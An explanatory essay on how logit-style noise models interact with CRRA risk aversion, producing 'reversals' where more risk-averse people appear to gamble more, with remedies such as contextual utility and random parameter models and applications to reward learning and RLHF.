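Economists compare people by their relative risk aversion, ρ, but changing ρ also changes the scale of utility in the CRRA formula. If an analyst keeps the precision β fixed while ρ varies, the logit rule can predict that a more risk-averse person will gamble more often than a less risk-averse one. Wilcox found this for a particular class of lotteries. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester 2015, final version 2018) showed that it happens for practically every pair of lotteries that economists use to measure risk aversion.

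### A gamble against a sure $5

In their opening example, a person chooses between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise, or $6.90 on average. People with ρ below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, and everyone more risk-averse prefers the $5. The table uses the logit rule with β = 1.

| ρ | Expected utility of the gamble minus utility of $5 | Probability of gambling |
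|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | −1.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 0.22 |
| 1 | −1.20 | 0.23 |
| 2 | −0.70 | 0.33 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.44 |

The probability of taking the gamble falls until ρ reaches about 0.75 and then climbs towards one half, although it should keep falling as ρ rises. A person with ρ = 5 would pay more to avoid the gamble than a person with ρ = 0.75, yet takes it twice as often.

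The effect comes from the CRRA utility function, under which the marginal utility of money at x dollars is x^(−ρ). This equals 1 at x = 1 for every ρ, but above $1 it falls faster when ρ is larger. At ρ = 5, the utility of a billion dollars exceeds the utility of $1 by less than 0.25. The expected utilities of any two lotteries with payoffs above $1 therefore differ by less than 0.25, so the logit rule with β = 1 makes every choice between them nearly a coin toss.

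This does not reflect a weaker preference, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. When an analyst applies the same β to people with different values of ρ, the CRRA formula in effect makes the choices of more risk-averse people noisier.

An analyst who observes this choice many times therefore cannot tell from these choices alone whether someone who gambles 25 percent of the time has a ρ of 0.5 or 1.15. If someone never gambles, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ρ is 0.75, where the predicted probability of gambling is lowest, even if the true value is 5.

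Larger payoffs lower the ρ at which the probability of gambling starts to rise. With payoffs of $100, $6,000 and $500, this turning point is about a third. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that it approaches 0.19, the level at which the person is indifferent, as the payoffs grow. The turning point also depends on the unit of currency, because writing the original payoffs in cents has the same effect as multiplying them by 100. Changing β would not move it, because β multiplies the utility difference by the same amount at every ρ.

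### Estimates from Danish adults

Apesteguia and Ballester examined how much this matters in practice by reanalysing an experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, in which 253 Danish adults made 7,928 choices between lotteries paying up to 4,500 kroner. One pair offered an even chance of 3,850 or 100 kroner against an even chance of 2,000 or 1,600. For this pair the turning point is ρ = 0.29. Fitting the standard logit model to these data gives an average risk aversion of 0.66, and the turning point is below that in 22 of the 36 pairs in which neither lottery was plainly better.

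They compared that model with a random parameter model, which puts the noise in ρ instead of in the utilities and does not have the problem. To identify the most risk-averse participants, they ranked everyone by how often each person chose the riskier lottery, a method that relies on neither model.

| Sample | ρ, standard logit | ρ, random parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 participants | 0.66 | 0.75 |
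| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.46 | 1.87 |
| Most risk-averse fifth, with precision fixed at the value for all participants | 0.71 | 1.92 |

Nobody knows the participants' true risk aversion, so the gap between the columns does not by itself show which model is wrong. The precision estimates are more revealing. In the standard model, β rises from 0.275 for the whole sample to 129 for the most risk-averse fifth, a factor of about 470, while the corresponding figure in the random parameter model hardly changes, from 2.5 to 2.7. It is hard to believe that cautious Danes are hundreds of times as precise as the average. But when ρ rises from 0.66 to 1.46, the utility of an extra krone at 2,000 kroner shrinks by a factor of about 450, and the larger β almost exactly offsets this. When the analyst does not let β rise, as in the last row, the estimate of ρ barely exceeds the average for the whole sample.

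### Giving each person their own precision

The last two rows of the table suggest that the standard model can be defended by estimating β along with ρ. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, credit this point to Levon Barseghyan and colleagues. They checked it by estimating a separate ρ for each participant in the Danish experiment. The standard model's estimates fell in a narrow range when all participants shared one β, but most agreed with those from other models when each participant had their own. Conte and Hey (2018), in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, go further and conclude that the standard model does not have the drawbacks that Apesteguia and Ballester describe.

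The defence largely succeeds for estimating one person's ρ from one experiment. Making the precision a free parameter cuts the gap between the two models from 1.2 to 0.4 in the most risk-averse fifth of people. The defence works less well for comparing people or predicting what they will do when the stakes change.

Wilcox had already found the limits of this approach in an experiment by John Hey, in which 53 people each made 500 choices between lotteries with payoffs of £0, £50, £100 and £150. Wilcox estimated ρ and β separately for each person and found that the logarithm of β rose almost linearly with ρ, with β increasing 69-fold for each extra unit of ρ. This is equivalent to rescaling everyone's utility so that, at a payoff of about £69, an extra pound adds the same utility for each person.

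In sixteen of the experiment's pairs, the riskier lottery had the same average payoff as the safer one but more spread. The model predicts that more risk-averse people choose the safer lottery more often in all sixteen only if the point of equal value is above about £60. The estimate of £69 was just high enough. But if the same people faced payoffs of £100, £150 and £200, utility above £100 would again be almost flat for the most risk-averse, and the model would again predict that they choose nearly at random. Any fixed relation between precision and risk aversion has this problem once the stakes are high enough.

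*Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) illustrates this with two people, Anne and Bob. Anne's ρ is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.3. The noise is normal instead of logistic, with a variance of 0.5 for Anne and 1 for Bob, so Anne is both more risk-averse and more precise. The table gives the probability that each chooses the sure sum over a 50–50 gamble between the two other amounts.

| Choice | Anne | Bob | Anne, payoffs tripled | Bob, payoffs tripled |
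|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, or $4 and $12 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| $10, or $4 and $16 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| $14, or $6 and $22 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

At the original stakes Anne plays safe more often, as the more risk-averse person should, but when the payoffs triple, Bob plays safe more often. Sung and Wincelberg call this a reversal. It occurs because multiplying every payoff by k multiplies Anne's utility differences by k^0.2 and Bob's by k^0.7. The ratio of Bob's differences to Anne's therefore grows without limit as k increases, and eventually outweighs any fixed advantage Anne has in precision. In the first row this happens when the stakes roughly double.

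An economist who ran only the tripled experiment would conclude from the raw choices that Bob is more cautious than Anne, but would conclude from fitting the model to the same choices that Anne is more risk-averse. Real people who are more risk-averse do not seem to take more risks, at least at laboratory stakes. Sung and Wincelberg cite an experiment Bruner published in 2017, in which more risk-averse participants were less likely to choose the riskier of two lotteries with equal averages.

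They prove that the problem extends beyond the normal distribution and these particular numbers. For any two people with different values of ρ, there is a pair of lotteries with equal averages for which the more risk-averse person chooses the safer one less often. This holds whatever the shape of each person's noise, provided the probability of choosing a lottery rises smoothly with its advantage in utility.

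1. Scale up the payoffs until the less risk-averse person's utility difference is as many times larger than the other person's as desired.
2. Replace the risky lottery with a small chance of playing it, and otherwise the safe lottery. Both utility differences shrink in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same.
3. When the differences are tiny, any smooth noise curve is close to a straight line. The less risk-averse person chooses the safe lottery more often as soon as the ratio from the first step exceeds the ratio of the two slopes.

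If utility is CRRA and each person's noise is the same for every pair of lotteries, then no method of estimating the noise can therefore rule out reversals at all stakes. The same is true of the other common family, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), where u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax))/a. Under CARA, adding the same sum to every payoff does not change a person's attitude to a gamble, but adding a large enough sum to both lotteries produces a reversal.

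### Comparing values with the range of outcomes

Wilcox concluded that the noise has to depend on the lotteries as well as the person. The argument starts from a theorem that John Pratt proved in 1964. Take any three sums of money, low, middle and high. Pratt showed that a more risk-averse person always has a larger value of

[u(middle) − u(low)] / [u(high) − u(low)]

The theorem concerns this ratio and does not imply that the difference in expected utility between two lotteries grows with risk aversion. In the example with $1, $5 and $60, the ratio is 0.07 at ρ = 0, 0.39 at ρ = 1 and 0.998 at ρ = 5. For someone extremely risk-averse, getting $5 instead of $1 is nearly as good as getting $60. A model in which more risk-averse people choose the safer lottery more often should therefore use ratios of utility differences.

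Wilcox's contextual utility model divides the difference in value by the range of utility in the pair:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)] / [u(best) − u(worst)]))

where best and worst are the highest and lowest payoffs that either lottery can give. The formula has no more parameters than the ordinary logit rule. Wilcox also gives a psychological reason for it. In experiments from the 1950s, people who had to identify musical tones confused the same tones more often when the whole set covered a wider range. If people judge lotteries in a similar way, the size of their errors should grow with the range of payoffs in front of them.

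In the example, the gamble's value minus the value of the $5, divided by the range, is 0.1 minus Pratt's ratio. This quotient falls steadily from 0.03 at ρ = 0 towards −0.9 as ρ rises. With β = 5, the probability of gambling falls from 0.54 at ρ = 0 to 0.19 at ρ = 1 and 0.01 at ρ = 5. Under CRRA utility, multiplying all the payoffs by 100 changes none of these figures, because the difference and the range change by the same factor. So raising the stakes would not make people more consistent, which an experiment could test.

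Wilcox tested contextual utility on Orme and Hey's data. The lotteries used three of four payoffs at a time (£0, £10, £20 and £30), and the same probabilities appeared with each set of three. Wilcox fitted four noise models to the choices with payoffs of £0, £10 and either £20 or £30, then used them to predict the choices with payoffs of £10, £20 and £30. The test was demanding because people chose the safer lottery 76 percent of the time in the first group and only 38 percent in the second. The table gives log likelihoods under expected utility, where values closer to zero are better.

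| Noise model | Fit to all three sets of payoffs | Prediction of the third set from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Logit on the difference in expected utility | −5,311 | −2,409 |
| Logit on the logarithm of expected utility | −5,449 | −2,373 |
| Random parameter model | −5,348 | −2,357 |
| Contextual utility | −5,297 | −2,303 |

Contextual utility predicted choices significantly better than all three rivals, though it did not fit the full data reliably better than the ordinary logit rule. The gain in prediction was modest, and across the 4,000 predicted choices, contextual utility gave the chosen option a typical probability of 56 percent, compared with 55 percent for the ordinary logit rule and 50 percent for a coin flip. Wilcox let each person's utility take any increasing shape, without assuming CRRA, so the test supports measuring noise against the range of payoffs but does not directly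 show that people avoid reversals.

The guarantee that more risk-averse people choose the safer lottery more often covers only pairs of lotteries built from the same three payoffs. Apesteguia and Ballester give a counterexample with five payoffs. The riskier lottery pays $0 or $100 with probability 0.1 each, and $10 or $90 with probability 0.4 each. The safer one pays $50 with probability 0.9, and $0 or $100 with probability 0.05 each. Both average $50. With β = 20, contextual utility predicts that a person with ρ = 0.7 takes the riskier lottery 13 percent of the time, and a person with ρ = 0.9 takes it 18 percent of the time. Contextual utility fixes the utility gap between the best and worst payoffs, but the utilities of the payoffs between them still depend on ρ. At ρ = 0.9, even $10 has 79 percent of the utility of $100, so the two lotteries differ less in expected utility for the more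 risk-averse person.

### Noise in risk aversion itself

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend the random parameter model instead. Each time a person faces a choice, their ρ takes a new value around its usual level, and they pick whichever lottery is better at that value. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, then for a gamble that is worth taking only when ρ is below ρ*,

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[ρ* − ρ]))

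Here β measures how stable the person's risk aversion is. Utilities affect the choice probabilities only by determining ρ*, the level of risk aversion at which the two lotteries are equally good, so the scale of the utilities has no effect. In the example ρ* is about 0.19. With β = 2.5, close to the Danish estimate, the probability of gambling is 0.61 at ρ = 0, 0.31 at ρ = 0.5, 0.12 at ρ = 1 and 0.01 at ρ = 2. This probability falls as ρ rises for every pair of lotteries in which people with ρ below ρ* prefer the riskier one and people with ρ above ρ* prefer the other.

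The model fails on pairs where everyone has the same preference. Whatever ρ is, $10 is better than $9, so the model predicts that nobody ever picks the $9. People do make such mistakes, and a single one contradicts the model, just as it would a deterministic theory. Four of the Danish pairs were of this kind, and Apesteguia and Ballester added a tremble to handle them. Sung and Wincelberg point out that a model that draws only risk-averse values of ρ also predicts that nobody picks a lottery over a less spread-out version with the same average. Such a model cannot account for the differences between people that Bruner observed. Sung and Wincelberg also note that when there are three or more options, a more risk-averse person can still make the riskier mix of choices.

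The model is harder to use when a person's preferences have several parameters. Wilcox had to leave out a quarter of Orme and Hey's data because no convenient distribution of preferences could cover all four sets of payoffs. The model predicted the third set better than the ordinary logit rule did, but clearly worse than contextual utility did.

### Noise that changes smoothly from pair to pair

Contextual utility is one way for noise to depend on the pair. Sung and Wincelberg asked whether any other way could prevent reversals under CRRA utility. They let the noise vary freely between people and between pairs, provided that it is continuous, meaning that nearly identical pairs of lotteries have nearly identical noise. Reversals still occur for any two people with different values of ρ. They also occur if the analyst first converts each lottery into its certainty equivalent, the sure sum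 that the person finds equally good.

The argument is similar to the earlier one. Mixing both lotteries with a large chance of a common third lottery makes them nearly identical. By continuity, each person's noise then approaches a fixed level, while the ratio of the utility differences can still be made as large as needed.

This theorem does not apply to contextual utility, which is not continuous in the required sense. A one-in-a-million chance of winning $60 hardly changes a lottery, but it widens the range of payoffs as much as an even chance would. Contextual utility still produces reversals, as the example with five payoffs shows. A constant chance of error is also discontinuous, but it avoids reversals completely if more risk-averse people make fewer errors. The theorem leaves open whether some other discontinuous rule might work, which Sung and Wincelberg name as a question for future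 research.

They also identify which utility functions cause the trouble. Let A be the more risk-averse of two people, and write u″ for the second derivative of utility, which measures its curvature. Reversals are unavoidable exactly when the ratio

u_B″(x) / u_A″(x)

has no upper limit. For CRRA utility it is (ρ_B/ρ_A) × x^(ρ_A − ρ_B), which grows without limit as the payoff x grows. For Anne and Bob it is 0.375 × √x.

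Within a single experiment, an analyst can avoid reversals, but only by assuming that the more risk-averse person is sufficiently more precise than the other. How much more depends on the largest payoff. If payoffs never exceed $100, the ratio for Anne and Bob never exceeds 3.75, so reversals are impossible if both have noise of the same shape and Anne is at least 3.75 times as precise. The impossibility of avoiding reversals therefore concerns models that have to hold at every stake.

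Some families of utility functions keep the ratio bounded at all stakes. The simplest is a weighted average of two fixed curves,

u(x) = w × f(x) + (1 − w) × g(x)

where f is more risk-averse than g and the weight w takes the place of ρ. Suppose g is CRRA utility with ρ = 0 and f is CRRA utility with ρ = 2. In the first example, the difference in expected utility is then 1.90 at w = 0 and −0.70 at w = 1, and it moves between them in a straight line. The probability of gambling falls from 0.87 to 0.33 without ever turning back. Another family that works uses u(x) = ln(x + α), where a smaller α means more risk aversion. Two popular generalisations of the usual formulas, expo-power utility and hyperbolic absolute risk aversion with all its parameters free, do not escape.

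With the averaged curves, the analyst has to choose f and g in advance, and nobody can come out as more risk-averse than f. A bounded ratio also prevents reversals only at some noise levels. If Anne is careless enough, she will still take more risks than Bob, as she should in any reasonable model, but the utility function no longer makes this inevitable.

### Whether the test is too strict

Keffert and Schweizer accept the criticism of the standard model but think it sets too strict a requirement for other models. They argue that, for some pairs of lotteries, a more risk-averse person should not be expected to choose the safer one more often. Suppose one lottery pays $4 or $10 with equal chances, and the other pays $4 with probability 0.5, and $8 or $12 with probability 0.25 each. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between them. So is someone so risk-averse that they care only about the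 worst outcome, which is $4 in both. Everyone in between prefers the first lottery. A person with ρ = 1.5 would need about 6 cents extra to find the second equally attractive, but a person with ρ = 5 would need only about 1 cent. The preference for the safer lottery is therefore strongest at a moderate level of risk aversion, and it is not strange for a model's choices to follow the same pattern.

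Keffert and Schweizer therefore require safe choices to become more frequent with risk aversion only in pairs where this extra payment also rises. They prove that the payment rises in every choice between a lottery and a sure sum. The gamble against $5 is such a choice, so the standard logit model fails their weaker test too.

Adding the noise to certainty equivalents works better, since these are amounts of money and do not shrink towards zero when ρ rises. With β = 1 per dollar, the probability of taking the gamble over $5 falls from 0.87 at ρ = 0 to 0.10 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.02 at ρ = 5. Under CARA utility, this model passes Keffert and Schweizer's test for every pair. Under CRRA, it can fail badly when both options are risky, even in some standard experimental lotteries. Keffert and Schweizer propose a version that works for both families, which applies the noise to the payment that would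 make each option as good as the best one.

Sung and Wincelberg's theorem is compatible with this result because the two papers apply different tests. Sung and Wincelberg's test covers every pair in which one lottery is a more spread-out version of the other, including the pair with the common worst outcome of $4. Keffert and Schweizer's argument about that pair is persuasive, but it does not defend the standard model in the case of Anne and Bob, whose reversals occur in choices between a lottery and a sure sum.

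### Risk and discounting in reward learning

AI researchers who use Boltzmann rationality face the same problem whenever they fit a parameter that changes the curvature of the utility function. Apesteguia and Ballester give a general test: as a parameter rises, the probability of choosing an option keeps moving in the same direction only if the difference in value between the options does too.

A reward that is a weighted sum of features passes this test. If one route costs $2 more in tolls than another, raising the weight on tolls by 1 always lowers the value of the costlier route by 2 relative to the other. With β = 1, this divides the odds of choosing it by about 7.4, whatever the weight was before. The same holds for whole paths under the path rule, since their total rewards are also weighted sums. For the same reason, choices always move in the right direction if value is the average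 payoff minus a weight times its variance, as Apesteguia and Ballester prove. The averages of f and g above work in a similar way, because utility is linear in w. When someone plans ahead, changing the weights also changes their later choices, so action values are not linear in the weights and an analyst would have to check each case.

Discounted value is not linear in the discount factor γ. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, a person who receives $15,000 a year chooses between having a single payment raised to $20,000 in year 5 or to $21,000 in year 10. More impatient people should be less likely to wait for the larger sum. With values in thousands of dollars and β = 1, the logit rule predicts that 73 percent of people who do not discount the future will wait, compared with 26 percent of those with γ = 0.84. But at γ = 0.5 the prediction rises to 46 percent, because the extra money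 from either option is then worth almost nothing today.

This failure matters less in economists' experiments than the corresponding failure for risk. In the Danish study, which also covered delayed payments, it would have affected only people with annual discount rates above 425 percent. The two noise models gave average rates of 27 and 26 percent. The failure matters more when all the rewards are distant. A program that infers γ from behaviour with long-delayed consequences could infer that an impatient person is patient but chooses carelessly.

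In 2017 Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues introduced risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, which infers both a person's cost function and how much weight they give to bad outcomes. In a simulated driving game with ten participants, the method reproduced driving styles from risk-neutral to highly cautious and matched behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did. It uses linear programming and treats each action as the best one given the driver's attitude to risk. Because it involves no logit noise, it avoids the problem described here, but it has no natural way to explain an inconsistent driver.

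Minae Kwon and colleagues combined risk attitudes with the logit rule in a 2020 paper on robots that work with people. They note that many people prefer $100 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. A robot that models people as maximising average reward, with some noise, will predict such choices badly. They kept the logit rule but replaced average reward with the value from cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people distort payoffs and probabilities. In their user studies, the new model predicted people's suboptimal choices better and made collaboration safer and more efficient.

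In that theory, the value of a gain x is x^α, and a smaller α means more curvature. In their example, with β = 1 and no distortion of probabilities, the predicted share of people who take the sure $100 rises from 2 percent at α = 1 to 73 percent at α = 0.6, then falls to 60 percent at α = 0.2. If a robot sees someone take the $100 in 60 percent of such choices, an α of 0.81 and an α of 0.21 fit equally well.

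Both values predict the observed choice correctly, so a test of accuracy on similar choices would not reveal the mistake. But they predict very different behavior in other choices. At α = 0.81, the person would give up the gamble for any sure sum above $99. At α = 0.21, they would give it up for $45, and a robot acting on their behalf would accept large losses to avoid small risks. Observing choices at several different stakes would help to separate the two values. Wilcox's correction, which divides the difference in value by the range of values, would also help. With this correction and β = 10, the robot would expect the first person to take the $100 in 52 percent of choices and the second in 81 percent.

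## Noise that changes with the pair of options

The standard logit rule applies the same β to every pair of options. Contextual utility drops this assumption to make comparisons between people coherent, but people's mistakes are a more direct reason to doubt it. People hardly ever pick some options that are only slightly worse than the alternative, and they make more mistakes on some pairs than on others with the same difference in value.

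### Plainly worse lotteries

One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every sum of money, and a better chance of reaching some. A coin flip for $101 therefore dominates a coin flip for $100. Their average payouts differ by only 50 cents, so the logit rule predicts that the earlier risk-neutral person, with a β of 0.1 per dollar, takes the $100 flip 49 percent of the time. Raising β to about 5.9 would bring this error down to 5 percent, but the person would then almost never make a mistake when the averages differ by more than a dollar, which is far more consistent than people are in ordinary choices between lotteries.

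Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, had participants answer each question twice and compared three noise models. Fechner error models, which include the logit rule, predicted that participants would choose dominated lotteries more often than they did. The random parameter model could not explain the few such choices they made, and the model with a constant chance of error generally performed poorly.

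Choices of a dominated option can be rare. He and Natenzon's *Moderate Utility* describes a 2012 study in which Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer recorded thousands of choices by 21 Caltech students. The students picked the dominated lottery 4 percent of the time in one type of pair and 5 percent in another. The rate was higher when Drichoutis and Lusk tested 100 Greek undergraduates, 16 of whom chose a certain €2 over a certain €3.85.

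People avoid dominated lotteries only if the dominance is easy to see. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, used this pair:

| Lottery | Low payoff | Middle payoff | High payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $6 (5%) | $91 (3%) | $99 (92%) |
| Second | $6 (2%) | $8 (3%) | $99 (95%) |

The second lottery is the first with a 3 percent chance moved from $6 to $8 and another 3 percent chance moved from $91 to $99. Both changes are improvements, yet most people chose the first lottery. Noise that only blurs the difference in value could bring the choice close to 50–50, but it could not make most people choose the worse option.

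### Adding a tremble

The usual repair adds a tremble, with probability ω, to the logit rule:

P(A) = (1 − ω) / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)])) + ω/2

For dominated lotteries, Wilcox drops the logit part and sets the chance of a mistake at ω/2, no matter how small the difference in value. This assumes people notice the dominance unless their attention lapses. Wilcox also cites a 2001 study by Peter Moffatt and Simon Peters that found significant evidence of trembles even in experiments without dominated lotteries.

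AI researchers have used the same formula. Christiano and colleagues' model of video comparisons has a 10 percent tremble, so no judgement can have a probability below 5 percent. The standard Bradley-Terry formula for language models has no tremble. The table shows the tremble's effect when a judge prefers the clip with the lower estimated reward, with β = 1. The pull is the rate at which the log likelihood increases as the estimate moves towards the judgement.

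| Reward difference against the judgement | Probability, logit only | Probability with tremble | Pull, logit only | Pull with tremble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.3% | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0% | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Under the logit rule alone, more surprising judgements have more influence on the estimate. With the tremble, a mildly surprising judgement still influences the estimate, but a very surprising one has almost no effect because the analyst attributes it to a slip.

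Letting a surprising judgement hardly change the rewards is useful if the judge slipped, but harmful if the estimated rewards were wrong. Suppose a reward model rates a confident medical answer 10 points above a cautious one, and a doctor prefers the cautious one because the other contains a dangerous error. If each such judgement favours the opposite ranking by 19 to 1, three independent ones favour it by 19³, or nearly 7,000, to 1. But a program that adjusts rewards in small steps may never find that ranking, because each judgement barely moves the rewards from their starting values.

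### Equal differences, unequal error rates

A tremble adds the same chance of error to every pair, so it cannot explain why some pairs are harder to choose between than others with the same difference in value. In 1969 Amos Tversky and Edward Russo reported an experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan were asked to pick the larger of two rectangles. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon reproduce the results for three of the rectangles. Two had equal areas but different shapes, and the third was slightly larger than both. The inmates identified the larger rectangle 85 percent of the time when the smaller one had a similar shape, but only 67 percent when the smaller one had a different shape. Under the logit rule, β would have to be about 2.5 times as high for the similar pair as for the dissimilar pair.

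Because the inmates' answers were pooled, the result could also arise if some inmates consistently overestimated tall rectangles and others wide ones. The Caltech experiment is less open to this objection because the experimenters adjusted the lotteries for each student. They found a safe lottery and a risky one that the student chose about equally often, then offered each against a third lottery slightly better than the safe one. Students chose the third lottery over the safe one 95 percent of the time, but over the risky one only 78 percent of the time. With a constant β, the two rates should have been about equal.

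An example from the statistician L. J. Savage suggests why. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. Shown a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell, the child would immediately choose it over the first but still hesitate between it and the pony. The bell adds the same value in both comparisons, but it is the only difference between the bicycles, while choosing between a bicycle and the pony also requires the child to weigh all their other differences.

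### What precision might depend on

To allow for such effects, an analyst can let β vary with the pair:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A,B) × [V(A) − V(B)]))

Sung and Wincelberg point out that if β(A,B) can take any positive value, the formula implies only that the better option is chosen more than half the time. A useful model therefore has to specify what β depends on.

The most direct approach is to make β a function of measurable features and estimate the coefficients along with the preferences. John Hey in 1995, and David Buschena and David Zilberman in 2000, tried several functions of this kind. Suppose, for example, that ln β = 1 − 0.3k, where k is the number of payoffs the person has to consider, minus two. If one lottery is worth 1 more than the other, the person picks it 94 percent of the time when k is 0 and 75 percent of the time when k is 3. The analyst can estimate the size of the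 effect from the data but has to guess which features matter.

Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, derives the variation from a process of deliberation. The person imagines one possible result of each lottery at a time, with likelier results coming to mind more often, and adds the difference in utility to a running total. They choose A when the total reaches θ and B when it reaches −θ. If the differences have an average of μ and a variance of σ², and each is small compared with θ, then

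P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2θμ/σ²))

Because μ is the difference in expected utility, this is the logit rule with precision β = 2θ/σ², which is lower when the imagined differences vary more.

Suppose a risk-neutral person compares a flip that pays $101 or $1 with a flip that pays $100 or nothing. If both depend on the same coin, the first always pays $1 more, so σ is zero and the person never makes a mistake. If the flips use separate coins, the imagined difference may be $1, $101 or −$99. It still averages $1, but its standard deviation is about $71. With θ = $500, the person picks the better flip only 55 percent of the time.

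He and Natenzon study a broader class called moderate utility, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976. It divides the difference in value by a distance between the options:

P(A) = F([V(A) − V(B)] / d(A,B))

Here F is an increasing function, such as the logistic curve, and d obeys the usual rules for distances, including that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Thurstone's model with correlated shocks belongs to this class. The two bicycles share most of their shocks, which cancel when the child compares them, so the distance between them is small.

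He and Natenzon prove that choice frequencies fit some model of this class exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time, A must beat C more than 60 percent of the time. With a constant β, A must beat C more than 80 percent of the time, and under the logit rule the figure must be about 86 percent. The choices of rectangles and lotteries above satisfy the moderate condition but violate the stronger one. So do the choices of female túngara frogs, which pick mates by their calls.

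If three options have a clear order of preference, the moderate condition still rules out two of the six possible rankings of the three choice probabilities, and with five options it rules out more than 16 in every 17. But an analyst who estimates a separate distance for every pair will learn the order of the values and little about their sizes, because a large difference in value at a large distance can give the same choice frequency as a small difference at a small distance.

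Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, specify the distance between options in advance. In their model, a comparison is easier when the difference in value is large relative to how dissimilar the options are, and easiest when there is no tradeoff between them. For options with several features, one such distance is the sum of the absolute differences in value on each feature.

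In their phone plan example, a customer uses 11.35 gigabytes a month and currently pays $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte.

| Alternative plan | Saving on data | Extra monthly fee | Net saving | Net saving ÷ total differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 a month, $3.45 per gigabyte | $11.35 | $0.05 | $11.30 | 0.99 |
| $32 a month, $1.60 per gigabyte | $32.35 | $21.05 | $11.30 | 0.21 |

Both alternatives save the same amount, so a constant β implies the same error rate for both. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts more errors with the second alternative, where the customer has to weigh two large differences against each other.

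They tested their measures on large data sets of choices between lotteries, delayed payments and goods with several features. People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on problems with the most difficult trade-offs than on those with the easiest. They also took longer over the difficult problems and felt less certain. Near-indifference and differences between people could not fully explain these patterns. For lotteries and delayed payments, allowing for trade-offs improved the predictive power of leading models by 10 to 22 percent. The experimenters had set the values of some goods themselves, so they could count errors without first estimating anyone's preferences. But Birnbaum and Navarrete's lotteries remain a problem for any model that treats every case of dominance as easy.

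### Tests of prediction

The leading rival to expected utility is rank-dependent utility, in which people can give a payoff more or less weight than its probability, depending on where it ranks among the payoffs. When Wilcox tested contextual utility on Orme and Hey's data, he also compared the benefit of adopting rank-dependent utility with the benefit of changing the noise model.

When Wilcox fitted the models to all the data in the analysis, the theory seemed more important than the noise model. Switching from expected to rank-dependent utility, with contextual utility as the noise model, improved the log likelihood by 107. Changing the noise model improved it by at most 51, leaving aside the logit rule on log values, which fitted very badly. The noise model seemed more important for predicting choices with a new set of payoffs. There, changing the theory improved the log likelihood by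 at most 21, whereas switching from the ordinary logit rule to contextual utility under rank-dependent utility improved it by 113.

Even the larger gain is modest per prediction. The test also comes from one experiment, and Wilcox invented the winning noise model. Wilcox (2015) ran a new experiment in which contextual utility, decision field theory and a third model with pair-dependent noise all predicted better than the ordinary logit rule. That suggests the advantage comes from letting noise vary between pairs and is not specific to contextual utility.

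Drichoutis and Lusk reached a similar conclusion with a popular list of ten choices. In the first choice, one lottery pays €2 with probability 0.1 and €1.60 otherwise, and the other pays €3.85 with probability 0.1 and €0.10 otherwise. The probability of each lottery's higher payoff rises by 0.1 with each choice. Participants also answered a version with all payoffs multiplied by five. Drichoutis and Lusk combined Fechner error, contextual utility and the log form of the logit rule, which they call Luce error, with expected utility, rank-dependent utility and a mixture of the two. Estimates of risk preferences differed drastically between combinations, although expected utility was the least sensitive to the noise model. The mixture with contextual utility fit the data best and predicted new choices best.

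The list is a narrow test of contextual utility, because the best and worst payoffs are the same in nearly every question and the range changes mainly when the stakes rise. With ρ = 0.5, multiplying the payoffs by five more than doubles the effective precision under the ordinary logit rule but leaves it unchanged under contextual utility. Drichoutis and Lusk also left out the 16 students who had failed the question with two certain sums. If some of them had made a mistake by accident, excluding them removed choices that a tremble could have explained.

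### Setting β for each human judgement

In reward learning, a program can examine the text that people are judging, which gives it more information about each comparison than a list of payoffs would. In 2024 Shivam Singhal, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan adjusted β for the difficulty of a comparison, which they estimated from a model's predictions or from signals such as clicks and time spent. Economists do something similar with the features of lotteries.

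Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and set β separately for each judgement. A language model reads the prompt, the two answers and the human's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The precision is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k[c − D]))

where c is a threshold and k determines how abruptly β falls around it. In their larger test, k was 30 and c was 0.4, so a D of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gives 0.05. The reward model trains on the usual logit formula with these values in place of a constant.

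One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three judges prefer the wrong answer and one prefers the right one. If β is 1 for everyone, the fitted reward of the right answer is 1.1 lower than that of the wrong answer. If β is instead 0.05 for the wrong choices and 0.95 for the right one, that reward is 2.5 higher than the wrong answer's.

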